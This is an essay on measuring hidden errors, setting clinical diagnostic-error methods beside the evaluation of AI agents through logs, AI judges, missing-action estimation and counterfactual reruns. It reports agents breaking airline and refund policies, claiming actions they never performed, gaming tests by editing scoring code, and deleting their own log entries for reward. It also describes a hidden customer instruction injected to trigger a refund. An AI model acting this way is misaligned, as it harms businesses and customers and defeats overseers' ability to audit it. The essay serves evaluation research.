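# Clinical methods for measuring hidden errors, applied to the work of AI agents

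## How medicine counts unnoticed errors, and why agent work raises the same problem

A diagnostic error is a failure to work out in time what is wrong with a patient, or to explain it to the patient. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, uses roughly this definition, which comes from the US National Academies. Health researchers have spent decades trying to count these errors. The hardest to count are those nobody noticed, because the patient may have gone home satisfied and the notes may look fine. To find them, researchers send trained actors into clinics as patients, compare autopsy findings with the diagnoses doctors made while the patients were alive, and ask experienced doctors to reread old records.

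People who delegate work to AI agents now face a similar problem. An *agent* is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps using tools, such as a search engine, a code editor or an airline's booking system. People often cannot tell whether an agent's work is good by looking at the result, for much the same reason that a patient cannot judge a diagnosis. They delegated the task because they lacked the time or knowledge to do it themselves.

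An *unobserved error* is a mistake that nobody involved has recognized as one. An *escaped error* is a mistake still present when the work has passed all its checks and somebody uses it. Suppose a doctor unknowingly prescribes the wrong dose of a drug. Until the pharmacist reads the prescription, the error is unobserved but has not escaped. If the pharmacist misses it and the patient takes the drug, the error has escaped. It is no longer unobserved once the patient falls ill and the doctor works out why. Counting either kind of error requires a *reference standard*, which is whatever the person counting accepts as true when deciding whether the work was wrong.

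The easiest way to count errors is to wait for complaints. *Comparison of patient exit interviews with unannounced standardised patients*, a study of 16 HIV clinics in Lusaka, Zambia, shows how much patients leave out. Researchers met 1,111 patients before their appointments and explained what the exit survey meant by things like an unfriendly provider or a long wait. Another 2,415 patients answered the same survey without the briefing. The briefed patients were more likely to report a bad experience. Any patient can see problems like these, but patients usually can't tell when a diagnosis has been missed.

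Staff are not much better placed to notice errors because, as AHRQ points out, doctors and hospitals often never learn how a patient's illness turned out. Hospitals do run incident-reporting systems, and the best figures on what those systems catch come from *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a July 2025 report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG). The inspector general's office had already investigated the care of 770 Medicare patients and found 299 events that harmed them. It then asked the hospitals about those events, and the replies covered 266 of them. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that 49 percent of the 266 were absent from the hospital's systems, and that the office could not tell for another 16 percent. Staff had not thought of 46 percent of the missed events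 as harm. Harm is not the same as error, since some of it happens under good care. Calculating the 49 percent required an independent search of the same patients' care, because incident reports alone would not have been enough.

Researchers have tried to estimate the rate of diagnostic error in at least eight ways: autopsies, surveys of doctors and patients, standardized patients, second readings of scans and tissue slides, laboratory audits, malpractice claims, case reviews and voluntary reports. Claims and voluntary reports depend on somebody noticing the error, so they are poor at measuring unnoticed errors. Standardized patients, autopsies and case reviews do not depend on this, though each has other weaknesses.

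### Actors with a scripted illness

A standardized patient is a healthy person whom researchers train to present one illness in the same way at every visit. A script sets out the symptoms, medical history and personal background. For *Irrational Use of Medicine in the Treatment of Presumptive Asthma*, a study of rural clinics in southwestern China, researchers recruited five women of about 25 and had a hospital examine them, so that no real symptom would confuse the doctors. The women trained for about two weeks, partly to learn set phrases for refusing invasive procedures. Standardized patients arrive unannounced and behave like ordinary patients. After the visit, researchers compare what the doctor asked, concluded and prescribed with answers they fixed beforehand. For *Tuberculosis care provided by private practitioners in an urban setting in Indonesia*, an ethics committee let researchers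 send standardized patients without the doctors' consent, because asking for it would have biased the results.

The method's great advantage is that the script serves as the reference standard. The researchers chose the patient's condition, so nobody has to work it out afterwards.

In August 2015, Gao, Zhang and colleagues sent 61 such actors to randomly chosen village clinics and township health centers in three Chinese provinces (*The impact of provider-patient communication skills on primary healthcare quality*, 2024). The actors pretended to have symptoms of diarrhea, tuberculosis or unstable angina, a dangerous form of chest pain. The doctors got the diagnosis wrong in 57.5 percent of the 504 completed visits, and the consultations lasted 3.2 minutes on average.

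The researchers also gave the doctors a written test on the same illnesses. The doctors diagnosed 61.1 percent of the written cases correctly, against 42.5 percent in the clinic, so a test of knowledge would have made them look a good deal safer than they were. The actors were willing to see the same doctor again after 59.3 percent of the 504 visits. Together with the clinic diagnosis rate, this means that in at least 85 visits, and possibly many more, the doctor made a wrong diagnosis and the actor would still have come back.

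The method measures only what the scripts cover. An actor can describe chest pain but cannot present a tumor that would show up on a scan, and a single visit does not test whether the doctor follows up a month later. The count also leaves out doctors who are away when the actor visits (in the Indonesian study, the actors managed to visit 254 of 320 selected doctors), and a doctor who realizes the patient is an actor may not behave as usual.

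### Autopsy against the diagnosis in life

In an autopsy study, researchers compare the diagnoses that doctors recorded before a patient's death with those that pathologists establish after it. They then grade each mismatch by whether the right diagnosis might have changed the outcome.

*Clinicopathological discrepancies in the diagnoses of childhood causes of death* (Leulseged, Bethencourt and colleagues, 2024) examines the diagnoses recorded for children who died between the ages of one month and five years. The data came from CHAMPS, a network that investigates child deaths at sites in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia. CHAMPS staff use needles to take tissue from the brain, lungs, liver and heart rather than performing full autopsies. They also collect blood and spinal fluid, and laboratories test the samples for many infections. A panel of pediatricians, pathologists, microbiologists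 and public health officials then decides what killed the child. The study used the panel's decision as the reference standard, and the recorded diagnoses disagreed with it in 348 of 881 deaths (39.5 percent). The researchers classed 82 percent of the individual errors as major, meaning that the right diagnosis would or might have affected survival. Doctors had recognized malaria, for which quick tests exist, in 80 percent of the children in whom it contributed to death. For sepsis, the figure was 37 percent.

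This reference standard is strong but not independent of the doctors' diagnoses, because the panel reads the clinical notes as well as the laboratory results. This probably biases its conclusions somewhat toward the doctors' own and so hides some errors. Of the 1,454 children CHAMPS enrolled in the age group, the comparison also excluded 498 who had no available clinical records and 75 who died before reaching a health facility. Autopsy cannot detect a wrong diagnosis that the patient survived, and among patients who died, it covers only those somebody chose to examine. A wrong diagnosis also does not always lead to wrong treatment. Leulseged and colleagues note that fluids, oxygen and antibiotics help with many conditions, so some misdiagnosed children may have received suitable care anyway.

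### Experts rereading the record

Case review uses old records, so it doesn't require actors or patient deaths. Researchers draw a sample of records, and experienced doctors read each one and decide whether the treating team missed a chance to make the right diagnosis in time.

In *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, Marx, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) applied the method to five Swiss hospitals. They put 3,557 admissions from 2022 in random order and worked down the list. Two internists independently read each file in chronological order and filled in a 13-item questionnaire. In the last item, they rated whether there was a missed opportunity on a scale from one to seven, and a score of five or more counted as an error. Senior colleagues helped settle cases where the two were unsure or disagreed. The team had decided in advance to stop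 after finding at least 50 patients with an error, and it ended with 52 in 347 files, or 15 percent (95 percent confidence interval 11.6 to 19.1). The errors had harmed 43 of the 52 patients.

In one of their cases, a patient arrived with fever and a red, swollen leg with blood-filled blisters, and the team diagnosed erysipelas, a skin infection. Overnight the patient's blood pressure fell, and the doctors suspected a clot in the lungs. By the next morning the patient needed emergency surgery for necrotizing fasciitis, a fast-moving infection that destroys tissue. The reviewers could call this a delayed diagnosis because the correct diagnosis appeared later in the same file.

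Here the reference standard is the reviewers' own judgment, based on what the file contains. When the right answer was never found, or was found at a hospital outside the network, they had much less evidence. They could identify the causes of an error only if someone had written them down. Hindsight, by contrast, biases them toward finding errors, because a reviewer who knows about the surgery may find the blisters more telling than they were at the time. Reading the file in chronological order reduces that effect but does not remove it. The random ordering of patients included only those who had consented to research use of their data, about half of those admitted.

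### Why these rates cannot go in one ranking

The figures of 57.5, 39.5 and 15 percent measure errors in different groups of patients, so they can't show whether rural Chinese clinics are worse than Swiss hospitals, or support any other ranking. The 57.5 percent is a share of first visits for three illnesses that the researchers selected. The 39.5 percent is a share of deaths, and since misdiagnosis can kill, errors are likely to be more common among patients who died than among all patients. The 15 percent is a share of hospital admissions, most of which ended with the patient going home. Differences in skill and equipment surely affect the results too, but these three figures alone don't show by how much.

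The measured error rate depends on how an error is defined, even when the method stays the same. Marx and colleagues compare their 15 percent with the 7 percent that a recent US study found among medical inpatients using similar methods. They suggest that part of the gap comes from their broader definition, which counts a missed opportunity even if nobody reached a final diagnosis. The counting rule also matters in the CHAMPS data. Of the 464 children with more than one cause of death, 388 had at least one cause that doctors had not diagnosed in life, which is already more than the 348 deaths in the headline figure. *Framing diagnostic error* cites annual estimates for the United States of 40,000 to 4 million cases.

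AHRQ concludes that a hospital should combine several methods, because any one alone will have limited effect. This is sensible advice for finding errors, but it does not produce a single error rate. Someone deciding whether to trust a particular clinic with a particular kind of patient would still want the rate for such patients at that clinic.

### A reservation that the agent should not have cancelled

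*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes an agent error that has the same structure as a missed diagnosis. A customer asks an airline's AI agent to cancel a reservation. The airline's policy does not allow the cancellation, so the agent should refuse, but it cancels the reservation anyway and the conversation ends politely.

That single attempt at the task, from instruction to finish, is a *run*. The stored record of it is the *log*: the messages, any reasoning the agent stated, its calls to tools such as the cancellation function, and the results of those calls. Im's experiment used tau2-bench, a public test in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop. The test's designers specified in advance what the database should look like after each task, so a *checker*, a program that compares the result of a run with a fixed specification, fails this run.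 A *reviewer* is a person or an AI model that judges whether work contains an error, and an AI model in this role is an *AI judge*. The AI judge in the experiment read the conversation and the tool calls and passed the run.

The customer will not complain, because they got what they asked for. The airline bears the loss, but nobody who would object was in the conversation.

Im collected 2,160 runs. The AI judge repeated its own verdict 98.2 percent of the time when it judged the same run twice, but it agreed with the checker on only 56.2 percent of runs, so its consistency was no sign of accuracy. In a sample of 120 runs, two human annotators confirmed 11 forbidden changes to the database, all of which the judge had passed. It still passed all 11 when given the policy document. A judge built on the strongest model in the study passed six of them without the policy document. With the document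 it caught all 11, but it also marked most of the correct runs as failures. The agents ran on GPT-4.1 and a smaller version of it, which are old models, so how often they broke the rules is weak evidence about current agents. The checker worked because somebody had written down the right answer to every task, and Im observes that a company serving real customers has no such list.

Reports from companies suggest that similar things happen outside experiments, but these are anecdotes and cannot show how often. According to Digital Today, IBM executive Suja Viswesan described a customer-service agent that ignored the refund policy and approved refunds on its own. Fortune (2026) warns that when customers cannot tell how a decision was made, mistakes show up later in lost customers and regulatory filings, rather than as immediate complaints. Even where a checker exists, it may not catch such errors.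 *Beyond Task Completion (2026)* points out that scoring by outcome gives an agent that bypassed an authorization step the same mark as one that followed every step.

### The auditability argument

Agents do have something that doctors lack. Every run can leave a log without anyone sitting down to write notes, and an engineer can often start the same task again from the same point, which no clinic can do with a consultation. From this follows an optimistic argument for delegating work to agents on the strength of measurement:

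1. An agent's work leaves a full record.
2. People can rerun the runs they have recorded.
3. Somebody can establish the truth about each run, that is, whether it contained an error.
4. Reviewers can recognize that truth when they examine the run.
5. The errors in a sample of runs predict the errors in future runs.
6. Therefore a decision to delegate can rest on the measured rate of error.

The conclusion needs all five premises, and strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. A perfect log of the cancelled reservation is of little use if the reviewer reads it and still passes the run. Agents seem to have the advantage over medicine on the first two premises. Clinical researchers have always struggled with the other three, and better records do not obviously make them true.

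With a standardized patient, the correct answer comes from the script, and with an autopsy it comes from tissue. For an agent applying a refund policy, it comes from the policy, and written policies have gaps. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) audited two parts of tau2-bench, the family of tests that Im used, and found cases where the rules were missing, ambiguous or contradictory, so that more than one action was defensible but the test accepted only one. Every model behaved less consistently across attempts on the affected tasks. Some of what a checker counts as agent error on these tasks is therefore a gap in the policy. Medicine sometimes has the same problem. AHRQ notes that most conditions have no accepted standard for how long a diagnosis should take, and that experienced clinicians can disagree about whether an error occurred.

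On the fourth premise, Im's 11 forbidden changes are already evidence against at least some AI judges. Human reviewers, the obvious alternative, can disagree with each other. Marx and colleagues report that their two internists, given the same file and questionnaire, reached different verdicts in 48 of 347 cases.

The fifth premise is probably harder to satisfy for agents than for doctors. In 2024, Gao and colleagues published what actors had seen in rural clinics in 2015. Those findings might still be informative, because the people in a clinic and their training change slowly. But a company can replace the model behind an agent overnight. Im's study, published in November 2026, used agents running on model versions from April 2025.

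## What an agent's log records and what it leaves out

Clinical researchers have compared doctors' charts with better evidence of what happened in the consulting room and found that the charts are a poor record. Agents' logs avoid some of the reasons for this, but not all of them. This matters because the optimistic argument for measuring agents assumes that an agent's work leaves a full record.

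### Doctors write their own charts

A doctor usually writes up a visit afterwards, and reviewers later judge the doctor by what the chart contains. In *How well does chart abstraction measure quality?*, Luck, Peabody and colleagues (2000) tested how much charts leave out. They sent standardized patients, who are actors trained to portray a case, on 160 visits to 20 doctors at two US clinics for military veterans. After each visit the actor filled in a checklist of what the doctor should have done, and the researchers scored the chart against the same criteria. The doctors had done 68 percent of what they should have according to the actors' checklists, but 54 percent according to the charts.

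Most of the gap came from omissions, since the charts contained only 70 percent of the necessary care that the actors reported. But when an actor marked a step as skipped, the chart recorded it as done about one time in five. These two kinds of mistake partly cancel out in the total score, so the chart and the actor disagreed more often than the gap between 54 and 68 suggests, on roughly a quarter of the items judging by these figures.

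Actors can misremember, so later researchers used hidden recorders. *How accurate is the medical record?* (Weiner, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compared 105 notes with secret audio recordings of the same visits. The doctors had left out 455 findings and written down 181 that were never made. In 21 cases the note justified a higher bill than the recording did, and in four cases a lower one.

Software can make this worse by filling in standard text. In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019), observers followed nine emergency doctors through 180 visits. The doctors believed the study was about how they spent their time. The observers confirmed only 53 percent of the recorded physical examinations that an onlooker could have verified. The unconfirmed examinations were mostly unrelated to the reason for the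 visit. Among patients with abdominal, urinary or genital complaints, observers failed to confirm 3 of 55 recorded examinations of that part of the body, but 27 of 33 recorded examinations of the ears, nose and throat.

Charts also omit some kinds of care more often than others. The systematic review *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* includes a comparison of charts with audio recordings, in which the charts captured 83 percent of blood pressure measurements but only 31 percent of advice about smoking. A reviewer who worked only from those charts would conclude that the doctors advised patients about smoking much less often than they did.

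### The agent's summary and the agent's log

The software around an agent normally writes the log as the agent works, so the log includes tool calls whether or not the agent would have thought them worth mentioning. The agent's closest equivalent to a medical chart is the summary it writes when it finishes. For a coding agent, this includes the commit message, a short note attached to each saved set of changes.

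In *TinyMonOS*, Monperrus (2026) compares an agent's commit messages with the transcript of its session. He had a Claude agent write a small operating system, along with the compiler and other tools that build it. Ten AI annotators then each read part of the transcript and listed every defect the agent had run into, with quotations that a script checked against the text. They found 127 defects, 60 of which appeared in the commit messages. Of the 113 defects in the product itself, 59 appeared there.

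Another 12 defects were in the agent's tests, and only one of those appears in a commit message. Some of the agent's improvised checks printed a success line such as "IDENTICAL" after an earlier step had failed, which misled the agent while it was looking for the cause of a problem. An auditor who read only the commit messages would not know that some of the tests had been unreliable.

Commit messages aren't meant to list every bug, so leaving one out is not dishonest. The agent noticed these defects and fixed them in the product, so they were neither unobserved nor escaped errors. Monperrus's count shows that a log holds far more than the agent's own account of its work, but not that reading the log would reveal mistakes the agent never noticed.

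### What logs reveal about successful runs

Better evidence on that comes from runs that a checker scored as successes. *Beyond Task Completion* examined runs by three models on tau-bench, an earlier version of the customer-service test that Im used. An AI judge read each transcript together with the company's policy and the expected solution. It asked whether the agent had

- obeyed the policy,
- described the policy correctly,
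- done what it told the customer it had done,
- reported prices and other data accurately,
- respected the customer's stated wishes, and
- answered the customer's questions.

A success that failed on any of these counted as corrupt. About 27 percent of GPT-5's successes were corrupt, as were 78 percent of Mistral-Large-3's on the airline tasks. In one recurring failure, GPT-5 promised an action after the customer had confirmed it but never made the tool call.

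The researchers read all 131 corrupt successes on the airline tasks and agreed with the judge on about 94 percent, which is good evidence that most of the violations were real. This doesn't show how many violations the judge missed, because the researchers didn't read the runs it had passed. The count also treats a misdescribed rule as equal to a forbidden refund, so 78 percent is not a rate of serious harm. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better, but the finding that the logs contained evidence of violations hidden by the pass mark should carry over.

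Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make the general case for analyzing logs in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. A coding agent that fails because of a small typing error gets the same score as one that fails by deleting a branch of the project. Agents have also passed tests by finding the answers online or changing the code that scores them. Log analysis can also show that a score is too low. On the airline part of tau-bench, Kirgis and colleagues found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had made the standard score understate leading agents' reliability by nearly 50 percent.

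Logs can also expose mistakes by the people running the test. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) evaluated an agent supplied with tau-bench and only afterwards discovered from the logs that the agent's instructions included examples from the test.

### A log can be unaltered and still incomplete

Logs are therefore better evidence than charts or pass marks. Whether a log is a full record depends on three easily confused properties: nobody has altered it, it includes every action, and the reasoning in it gives the agent's real reasons.

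Engineers have good tools for detecting changes to a log. In a hash chain, each entry includes a short code computed from the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. But the chain stays intact if an event was never logged. As Zhao (2026) writes in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, "No field reveals an event that was never written."

In an example invented by Zhao, a firm states that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the company. The agent emails an attachment to a press address, and its log shows that a user clicked to confirm in the chat window. But the firm's policy requires a separate server to issue an approval for that recipient and that attachment. The server has no such approval, and the mail system shows that the email went out. An auditor with only the agent's log could easily conclude that the email was approved, because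 the violation is clear only from records that the agent does not write. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, but Zhao points out that it does not specify which records would settle a particular claim.

Log entries can go missing by accident, such as when the software that carries them to storage crashes, or because someone or something deleted them on purpose. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, cites experiments in which agents deleted entries from their own logs when asked to, and also without being asked when deleting them raised their reward. An entry can also be present but useless. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that records a database query without the query's text or the data it returned.

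Stated reasoning is weaker evidence than a tool call. Researchers test it by adding a hint to a question, checking whether the hint changes the model's answer, and then looking for any mention of the hint in the reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 result that reasoning models mentioned such hints less than 20 percent of the time. But *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites other work in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to get the answer. A reviewer can reasonably use stated reasoning to find suspicious runs, though it is much riskier to clear a run because the reasoning sounds sensible.

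### Estimating the actions that no log recorded

A company with two incomplete logs of the same work can sometimes use capture-recapture to estimate how many actions are missing from both. Biologists use this method to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

For logs the formula is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of actions in the two logs, m is the number that appear in both, and N is the estimated total. Suppose one log holds 80 actions and the other holds 90, and 72 actions appear in both. The second log caught 72 of the 80 actions in the first, or 90 percent. If it caught 90 percent of all actions, and it holds 90, then there were 100. The two logs together contain 80 + 90 − 72 = 98 different actions, so two actions are in neither.

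The estimate's weak point is its assumption that the second log recorded the same share of all the actions as it did of those 80. If there were really 120 actions, and an outage stopped both logs from recording 20 of them, the logs would still hold 80 and 90 actions with 72 in common. The formula would still give 100, and no one could detect the other 20 from those three counts.

Theodoro tested the method on agent actions in November 2026. Two programs replayed recorded agent sessions, and a central service kept the true count of actions, which the estimate did not use. Three other records were incomplete: one from the programs making the calls, one from the systems receiving them, and one of the final state of the data and the outgoing messages. In the main test, Theodoro shut down the software relays carrying the first two records and restarted them 15 to 45 seconds later. This caused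 real losses, and on average 6.8 percent of a run's actions appeared in none of the three records.

Because the same outage hit both activity logs, Theodoro combined them into one list and used the final state as the second. The final state misses anything that a later action overwrote or undid, but it doesn't depend on the relays. Theodoro used the formula above to estimate the number of actions, then calculated a 95 percent interval around the estimate, a range meant to contain the true count 95 times in 100. The interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs. Each run had between 316 and 353 actions, and the estimate was typically off by about four. The calling programs' own log missed 63 actions on average.

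The final state was essential. When Theodoro applied the method to the two activity logs alone, the interval contained the true count in only 10 of the 277 runs. Both logs were missing the same stretch of time, so their close agreement on everything else made them look nearly complete. A company that keeps two logs but sends both through the same system has this problem.

Theodoro excluded 23 of the original 300 runs under rules fixed in advance, mostly because calls had gone out late, leaving 277. If all 23 count as failures, the result is 269 of 300, or just under 90 percent, and the method's reliability is "not shown" by the study's own standard. Counting them all as failures is probably too harsh, because most of the exclusions coincided with times when the laptop running the test had gone to sleep or was on battery, according to its power log. Twenty of the excluded runs also left full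 records, and the interval contained the true count in 19 of those. But Theodoro made these checks after seeing the main result, and the runs reused the same 216 recorded sessions, so they are not fully independent.

### When the estimate fails without warning

In four earlier studies, Theodoro took complete logs of live agents and simulated deleting entries from them, violating the method's assumptions one at a time. When all the assumptions held, about 95 percent of the intervals contained the true count. The table shows the percentage when one assumption failed.

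| What was wrong | Intervals that held the true count |
|---|---|
| The analyst matched entries by what the action did, without an exact ID | 89 percent on office tasks, 40 percent on infrastructure tasks |
| The agent used a batch tool, and no log listed the individual actions | 76 percent |
| A log lost all the entries from a batch together | 47 percent |
| The logs lost 12 actions in a row at a time | 56 percent |
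| Actions invisible in the final state went missing 1.2 times as often as the rest | 19 percent |

Theodoro had not planned the last two tests in advance. A wider interval fixed the problem of actions lost in a row but made the answer less precise. The live test used an interval of that kind. Fixing the other problems requires changes to how the company keeps its logs.

The batch tool is a problem because the logs don't cover the actions sent through it in detail. One call can run a script containing dozens of actions, and the agent in this study sent 86 percent of its actions that way. *Using standardised patients to measure physicians' practice* (2002) had a similar problem when it compared actors' checklists with hidden audio recordings. It had to leave out 287 items from the physical examination because even a better microphone could not pick up a doctor looking at a patient's fingers.

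The last row of the table is the most worrying because its intervals were hardly wider than usual, so the problem didn't show in them. If activity logs tend to omit actions that leave no trace in the final state, the logged actions overlap too much with those visible in the final state, and the estimate is too low. Medical charts have the same kind of bias when they record blood pressure readings but not advice about smoking.

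Theodoro concludes that someone has to check the assumptions by reviewing how the system is built, since nobody can tell from the estimate alone that it has failed. The reviewer would ask which programs can act, by what routes, who writes each log, and which records could go missing from several logs at once. Where one trusted counter numbers every action, reading the counter is simpler and the estimate is unnecessary. The first live test was promising, but it covered a single setup with no agent trying to hide anything, so the result may not hold for other systems.

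Even a good estimate of how many actions are missing cannot identify them or show whether any were wrong. The missing actions may well be wrong more often than the recorded ones. Suppose a network failure wipes out part of the log and also causes an agent to treat a successful payment as failed and repeat it. The error rate in the surviving entries would then be lower than the true rate, and knowing that 7 percent of actions were missing would not be enough to correct it.

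### What a perfect log would still lack

Even a log that held every action in full detail would begin with the client's instruction, which is usually a rough version of what the client wants. Suppose a traveler has a dinner in Boston at eight on Friday and asks an agent for the cheapest flight there that day, but doesn't think to mention the dinner. The agent books a flight that lands at 11 pm. The request, the search and the purchase all look right in the log because it has no record of the dinner.

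Software projects have the same problem. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that the maintainers of the projects in one well-known coding benchmark would have rejected half of the solutions that passed its tests. The tests captured what the code had to do, but the maintainers also cared about things the tests didn't cover.

Some of this information exists but is not in the log. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that a booking log may record the purchase but not whether the traveler first saw the final fare or the cancellation terms. A company could add that, though keeping everything creates privacy risks. Other facts would be missing however much the company stored. Zhao notes that a record of an approval does not show what the approver understood.

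The log also ends when the run does. The company has to learn from another source whether the traveler missed the dinner or whether a software change caused a crash three weeks later, and it may never find out.

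## Rerunning a task with one step changed

An engineer can sometimes find out whether an agent's error changed the outcome by putting the agent and its surroundings back as they were before a decision, changing that decision, and letting the agent carry on. Nobody can rerun a patient's care this way. An autopsy can show that a child had sepsis when the doctors recorded something else, but not that the right diagnosis would have saved the child. The CHAMPS researchers therefore had to judge whether an error might have affected survival.

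### Replay, resampling and counterfactual reruns

There are three ways to rerun the task in which the agent cancelled a reservation against the airline's policy. In an *exact replay*, software repeats the recorded actions and supplies the model's recorded answers, so the agent looks up the same booking and cancels it again. In *resampling*, the engineer restores the task to its state just before the cancellation and has the same model decide again. Because a model's output is partly random, it may refuse this time. In a *counterfactual rerun*, the engineer restores the same state but changes one thing, such as making the agent open the policy document instead of cancelling, and lets it continue from there.

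*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes software that records every exchange between an agent's program and its model or tools, adding only 23 microseconds per exchange. Replaying the recordings required no model calls and gave identical results 20 times in a row. The software can also take some answers from the record while running other parts live with new code. An engineer can use this to check that a repaired refund tool now blocks a mistake it once let through. In a benchmark of six recorded failures, the faulty code failed these tests and the repaired code passed them every time. However, an engineer can learn little from these tests about what the agent would do after the tool blocked the mistake.

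The simplest way to study the agent itself is to rerun the whole task. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this for 536 web tasks that teams of agents had failed. A full rerun reproduced the original failure 68 percent of the time. When they replayed the recorded steps up to the failure and let the agents continue from there, the failure recurred 81 percent of the time. They also repeated 54 successful runs three times each, and 39 of the 54 failed at least once.

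A rerun may therefore succeed without fixing anything. In one task, agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. The original run failed because the web pages they collected didn't contain the data. In a full rerun, the agents still lacked the data but gave the correct answer, 30 percent, while admitting that they were relying on general historical patterns.

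### Subtracting a placebo

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, remove lucky recoveries in the way that drug trials do, with a placebo. A model reads the log of a failed run, picks one step and proposes one replacement action. The software restores the state just before that step, executes the replacement, and lets the original agent continue to the end, five times over. It then restores the same state again, executes the agent's own original action, and runs five more continuations. The score is

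effect = success rate after the replacement − success rate after the original action

In one run, an agent handled a customer's claim for late deliveries. It paid the refunds, but the checker failed the run because the email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Two of the models that diagnosed this run proposed a different email at step 43. With the new email, 4 of 5 continuations succeeded, compared with 1 of 5 with the original. The effect is 80% − 20% = 60 percentage points.

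Five continuations per email are too few to judge a single run, so the score is informative only as an average over many runs. If the two emails were equally good and five successes fell at random among the ten continuations, the replacement would still get at least four of the five successes about one time in ten.

The placebo matters because a failed run often succeeds when restarted with nothing changed. Canale and Soulis restarted their failed runs at random steps without changing anything, and 27.7 percent of the continuations succeeded, even though they had already excluded runs that often recovered when restarted from their first irreversible action. Without the placebo, a worthless diagnosis could have scored almost 28 points.

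Comparing reruns with and without a change can also show that the change is harmful. Another model, diagnosing the late-delivery run, changed the amount of a refund at step 42, and none of the five continuations succeeded. With the original refund, three of five did. The change therefore lowered the success rate by 60 percentage points, which its raw success rate of zero would not have shown on its own.

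### What a single action can repair

Canale and Soulis built a simulated back office for an online retailer, with orders, refunds, stock and internal documents. The tasks contain traps, such as a memo with an innocuous title that changes the promised delivery dates for the period of a strike. An agent that skips the memo pays the wrong compensation. A checker compares the final records with the right answer, to the cent. The researchers kept a failure only if the agent had failed at least two of three attempts at the task and rarely recovered on restart. This left 62 systematic failures.

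Thirteen models diagnosed all 62 failed runs. They could not use the replacement action to coach the agent, because the software deleted or shortened any free text in it. Grok 4.7 had the best score, +51.3 points, with a 95 percent interval of 40 to 63, and the lowest score was +32.3. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking is unreliable. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting, and in a separate test the higher setting raised the smallest Claude model's score by 15 points. There is better evidence that one well-placed action can often rescue a failed run, although there were five runs that no model rescued.

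These results depend on an unusually convenient office environment. It is deterministic, meaning the same action in the same state always has the same result, and the software checked that every restored run matched the recording exactly. Small models produced all 62 failures, and one model produced 41 of them. A stronger agent, run three times on each of 70 tasks, had only three systematic failures, and the researchers could not use them because the agent recovered too often when restarted. Strong agents' errors may be mostly occasional, and occasional errors take many more continuations to study because the placebo often succeeds too.

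Some evidence comes from more realistic work. In *VERSE*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) replayed 298 failed attempts by a coding agent to resolve real issues in software projects. They rebuilt each project at its original version and reran the agent's recorded commands. Changing one step turned 50.3 percent of the failures into successes. They counted a repair only if it worked twice, which removes some of the effect of luck, but they didn't subtract a placebo result, so the figure isn't comparable with Grok's 51.3.

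Wang and colleagues also inserted single faults into successful runs. Only 35.7 percent of the 3,868 faults made the run fail. Duplicating a loop of retries almost always made it fail, while cutting short the text the agent could see almost never did. They could measure which errors mattered, whereas autopsy researchers have to estimate this. However, the faults were artificial, and real mistakes may be distributed quite differently.

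### Diagnosing afterwards and intervening live

Doctors who reread a patient's file have the benefit of hindsight, and a second experiment by Canale and Soulis measured something close to its effect. A model monitored each run in progress. Before every irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, it could let the agent proceed or replace the action, but it could make only one replacement per run. It wasn't told whether the run would fail, and the researchers mixed in 25 runs that were going to succeed.

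GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 when it diagnosed failed runs afterwards and +30.6 when it had to intervene live in the same runs, a gap of 14.5 points (95 percent interval 5 to 23). When live, the model tended to step in early and make the agent read something, but the agent could still repeat its mistake afterwards. In 40 percent of the runs, it intervened before the step it picked when it saw the whole log. Three other models did both tasks and none showed a clear gap, so this weakness may be specific to GPT-6.1 Sol. The result is still a reason not to choose a live supervisor based on how well it explains past failures.

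The five live supervisors were good at noticing problems. Each intervened in at least 59 of the 62 failing runs and in at most 8 of the 25 successful ones. However, they had many chances to intervene in each run, and the office's written policies contained the information they needed to judge it.

### Which step to blame

Changing one step can rescue a run without correcting the original mistake. Suppose an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Making it read the policy at step 5 would rescue the run, and so would correcting the amount at step 40. Canale and Soulis give full credit for either. That suits an operator who wants a working repair, but not a researcher who wants to know where the failure began.

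In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) tries to find the step that caused a bad outcome, using software that resamples each step many times and compares how often the run still ends badly. In his example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The harm happens when the agent issues the refund, but that step only carries out its earlier decision.

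Resampling one step also resamples everything after it, so resampling the order lookup will seem to help because the agent gets another chance to make the refund decision. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which resampling still makes a measurable difference, after which the agent is committed to the bad outcome.

That rule fails when two steps are jointly responsible. Suppose a run ends badly only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30 percent of the time. In the recorded run, both did. Resampling either step while keeping the other mistake lowers the chance of a bad ending from 100 to 30 percent, so each step seems to account for 70 percentage points. Those add up to 140 points, but resampling both steps lowers the chance to 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent, a drop of only 91 points.

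Shah divides them with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each step contributes with and without the other:

- With the other mistake kept in place, resampling the step removes 100 − 30 = 70 points.
- With the other step already resampled, it removes 30 − 9 = 21 points.
- The average is 45.5 points for each step, and the two shares add up to 91.

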